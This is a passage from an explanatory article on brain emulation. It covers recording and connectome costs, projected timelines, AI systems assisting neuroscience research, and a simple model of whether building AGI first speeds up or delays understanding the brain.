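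In larger animals, the obstacle is the volume of data. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. A human brain would take 860,000 times as many as the best optical methods now record. Researchers would also have to reach neurons deep inside the tissue without damaging it.

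Wiring maps have advanced faster. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for small animals today. For a complete map to cost around $1 billion, that figure would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses, may help. Researchers can also stain the enlarged tissue to see which proteins each synapse contains, something electron microscopes mostly cannot show.

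Computing power is no longer the main limit on simulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. The model was far from a copy of a human brain, because the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron several times too few synapses. The processors also spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

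Most models also leave out long-term changes in synapses. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. Researchers would have to follow synapses in a living brain to learn how they change over days, but the methods that show synapses in the most detail destroy the tissue. Researchers also haven't settled what a model needs to include, and Jeffrey Brown of the McGovern Institute says the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means.

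Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are very uncertain. The mouse could take up to ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, and the costs could be ten times higher. For the wiring alone, Schons sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million, while the McGovern Institute cites estimates of 10 to 15 years.

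These first emulations would be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many animals or people. Copying a particular person's brain, including their memories, would be even harder.

### Who would use a partial emulation first

Some people who worry about the risks of AI argue that research on brain emulation would speed up ordinary AI long before it produced an emulated person. Some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others, so researchers would understand some of its algorithms years before the rest. An AI company could then use what they had learned, such as a better learning rule, in an existing system without reproducing the features that make the brain human.

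Machine learning would make this more likely. Researchers who lack a measurement for a brain emulation can train the missing part of the model until the whole model performs well, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. Training for performance can more easily find a mechanism that works than the one the animal uses. Each gap filled this way could make the model more capable without making it a more faithful copy.

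The argument is persuasive if the brain has learning methods better than those of engineers, but the recent history of AI offers little evidence that it does. The argument also applies more to research on learning rules than to wiring maps, which show the brain's connections but not how the brain learns them.

Engineered AGI will probably arrive before emulation, whether or not the brain's algorithms are useful to engineers. If they are useful, engineers will probably use them before emulation is achieved, and if they aren't, studying them does little to slow or replace ordinary AI. The practical question is whether engineered AGI would then help with emulation.

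Engineered AGI could help with tracing neurons, writing models and choosing experiments, but it could not speed up every step. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature before researchers can test how they change. Researchers would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before they cut up a human brain, and a human scan would require months of chemistry and imaging. Even with superhuman planning, a human emulation would therefore probably take a year or more after AGI. If AGI came soon, that would still be much sooner than the late 2040s.

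### AI systems as neuroscientists

Understanding the brain would still be a goal after engineered AGI was built. Even if the way language models work reveals nothing about brains, a sufficiently capable model might find the explanation. AI systems have already begun to do parts of that research.

In a study that appeared online in late 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues gave language models and 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. This suggests that the literature contains patterns that experts miss and that help predict new findings. However, choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than thinking of the experiment.

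Other systems write the analysis themselves. In September 2025 Google researchers described one in which a language model writes a program, scores it on the data and keeps revising the most promising versions. They tested it on ZAPBench, a benchmark for forecasting the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The resulting program beat every published method, including a much slower one based on video.

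That is again only prediction, but a related project at Google DeepMind also produced models that scientists could read. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model search for short programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies as they learn which options bring rewards. The programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had designed. They also come closer to the compressed explanations Zador wants than anything a brain foundation model has produced.

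Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, attempts a whole research project. Given a dataset and an objective, it spends up to 12 hours reading papers, analysing data and proposing hypotheses. In one project it examined gene activity in ageing mouse brains and proposed why neurons in the entorhinal cortex are especially vulnerable. These neurons appear to lose proteins that keep an "eat me" signal off the cell's surface, and the loss might prompt immune cells to attack them.

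Scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79% accurate, including about 86% of those based on data analysis but only 58% of those that interpreted the findings. Collaborators estimated that one run did about six months of their work, but a scientist who relied on the interpretations without checking them would often be wrong.

By 2026 an AI system had also contributed key steps to Yamins and Nayebi's proofs about convergence between networks. At MIT, Brown is building AI agents to help complete wiring diagrams.

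All of these systems worked on existing data or needed none. The same is true of the advances in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within minutes. But testing a hypothesis about ageing neurons requires cells or animals, and some experiments cannot go faster even with more money or computing power. Burke and colleagues, for example, had to wait ten minutes between rewards because they were studying how mice learn at that interval.

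When AI speeds up only one step of a project, the other steps limit the overall gain, as the mouse connectome shows. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Google's PATHFINDER, a neural network trained to recognize what real neurons look like, has since cut proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. If that held for the entire brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million. The total would fall by a factor of only 25 to 38, because imaging would cost as much as before. Imaging would then make up more than half of the total, so further improvement in proofreading would save little.

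For this reason, Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply along a chain of dozens of steps that each depend on the one before. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that experiments on artificial networks might get around this problem by replacing some costly animal experiments. This could save a lot of time, but only where researchers have already shown that the network and the animal work alike.

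### A timing model

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not a forecast. Suppose neuroscientists have W years of work left at today's pace before they understand the brain, and AGI arrives in D years. Until then neuroscience proceeds at a fraction r of today's pace, perhaps because AI companies attract its money and students. When AGI arrives, W − rD years of work remain. AGI makes a share p of that work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, so the total time is

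T = D + (W − rD)(1 − p + p/s)

Engineered AGI is a detour if the total time with AGI (T) is longer than the direct route (W). If the direct route takes 40 years and building AGI takes 5 (D), with half of that time also counting toward the direct route's work (r = 0.5), then 37.5 years of work remain when AGI arrives. If AGI makes 60% of that work ten times faster, the remainder takes 37.5 × 0.46, or 17.25 years, for a total of about 22. If AGI makes only 5% of it ten times faster, the total is about 41 years, slightly longer than the direct route.

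| Change of inputs, with W = 40 | D | r | p | s | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI speeds up most of the work | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 22 |
| AGI does that work instantly | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | unlimited | 20 |
| AGI speeds up very little | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 41 |
| Neuroscience keeps its pace meanwhile | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 38 |
| AGI arrives late | 24 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 37 |
| AGI arrives late and speeds up less | 24 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 44 |

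The break-even point, where T equals W, satisfies

p(1 − 1/s) = (1 − r)D / (W − rD)

With the first set of inputs, p only has to be about 0.07. If r is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so AGI cannot be a detour however little it helps. In this model, then, AGI can be a detour only if pursuing it slows neuroscience down.

The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) reports that better tools, larger datasets and AI are transforming the field, while funding cuts in the United States threaten research and training. The cuts would justify a lower r only if the pursuit of AGI had caused them, because otherwise they slow the direct route too. AI has already shortened connectome tracing by years, so r could well be above 1, though nobody has measured how many researchers and how much money neuroscience has lost to AI companies.

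Estimates of D vary widely. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. With r at 0.5, a wait of 24 years raises the break-even p from 0.07 to about 0.48. A long wait therefore makes the detour claim much more plausible, provided that neuroscience runs at half speed throughout.

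The most important dispute is over p. Scientists spend much of their time reading, coding and writing, but that time counts towards p only if it delays the result. If a laboratory analyses one experiment while the next is running, faster analysis may not bring the answer any sooner. However, AGI that could run robots might speed up surgery, tissue preparation and imaging, which would raise p considerably. The value of s matters less once it is large, as the second row of the table shows.

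The formula leaves out some important possibilities. Besides doing the work faster, AGI might reduce how much of it is needed by finding the one measurement that decides between rival theories. Neuroscience might make AGI arrive sooner, in which case D would depend on r. The people who control AGI might have more profitable uses for it than studying the brain, or governments might restrict it.

W is the weakest input because it assumes that understanding the brain has a definite end point. Treating epilepsy, explaining how the cortex learns and explaining every quirk of a worm's neurons would take very different amounts of time. An AI system might also produce a theory that predicts and explains everything people ask of it, but that no person can follow. Whether the work would then be finished depends on whether people need to understand the brain themselves.
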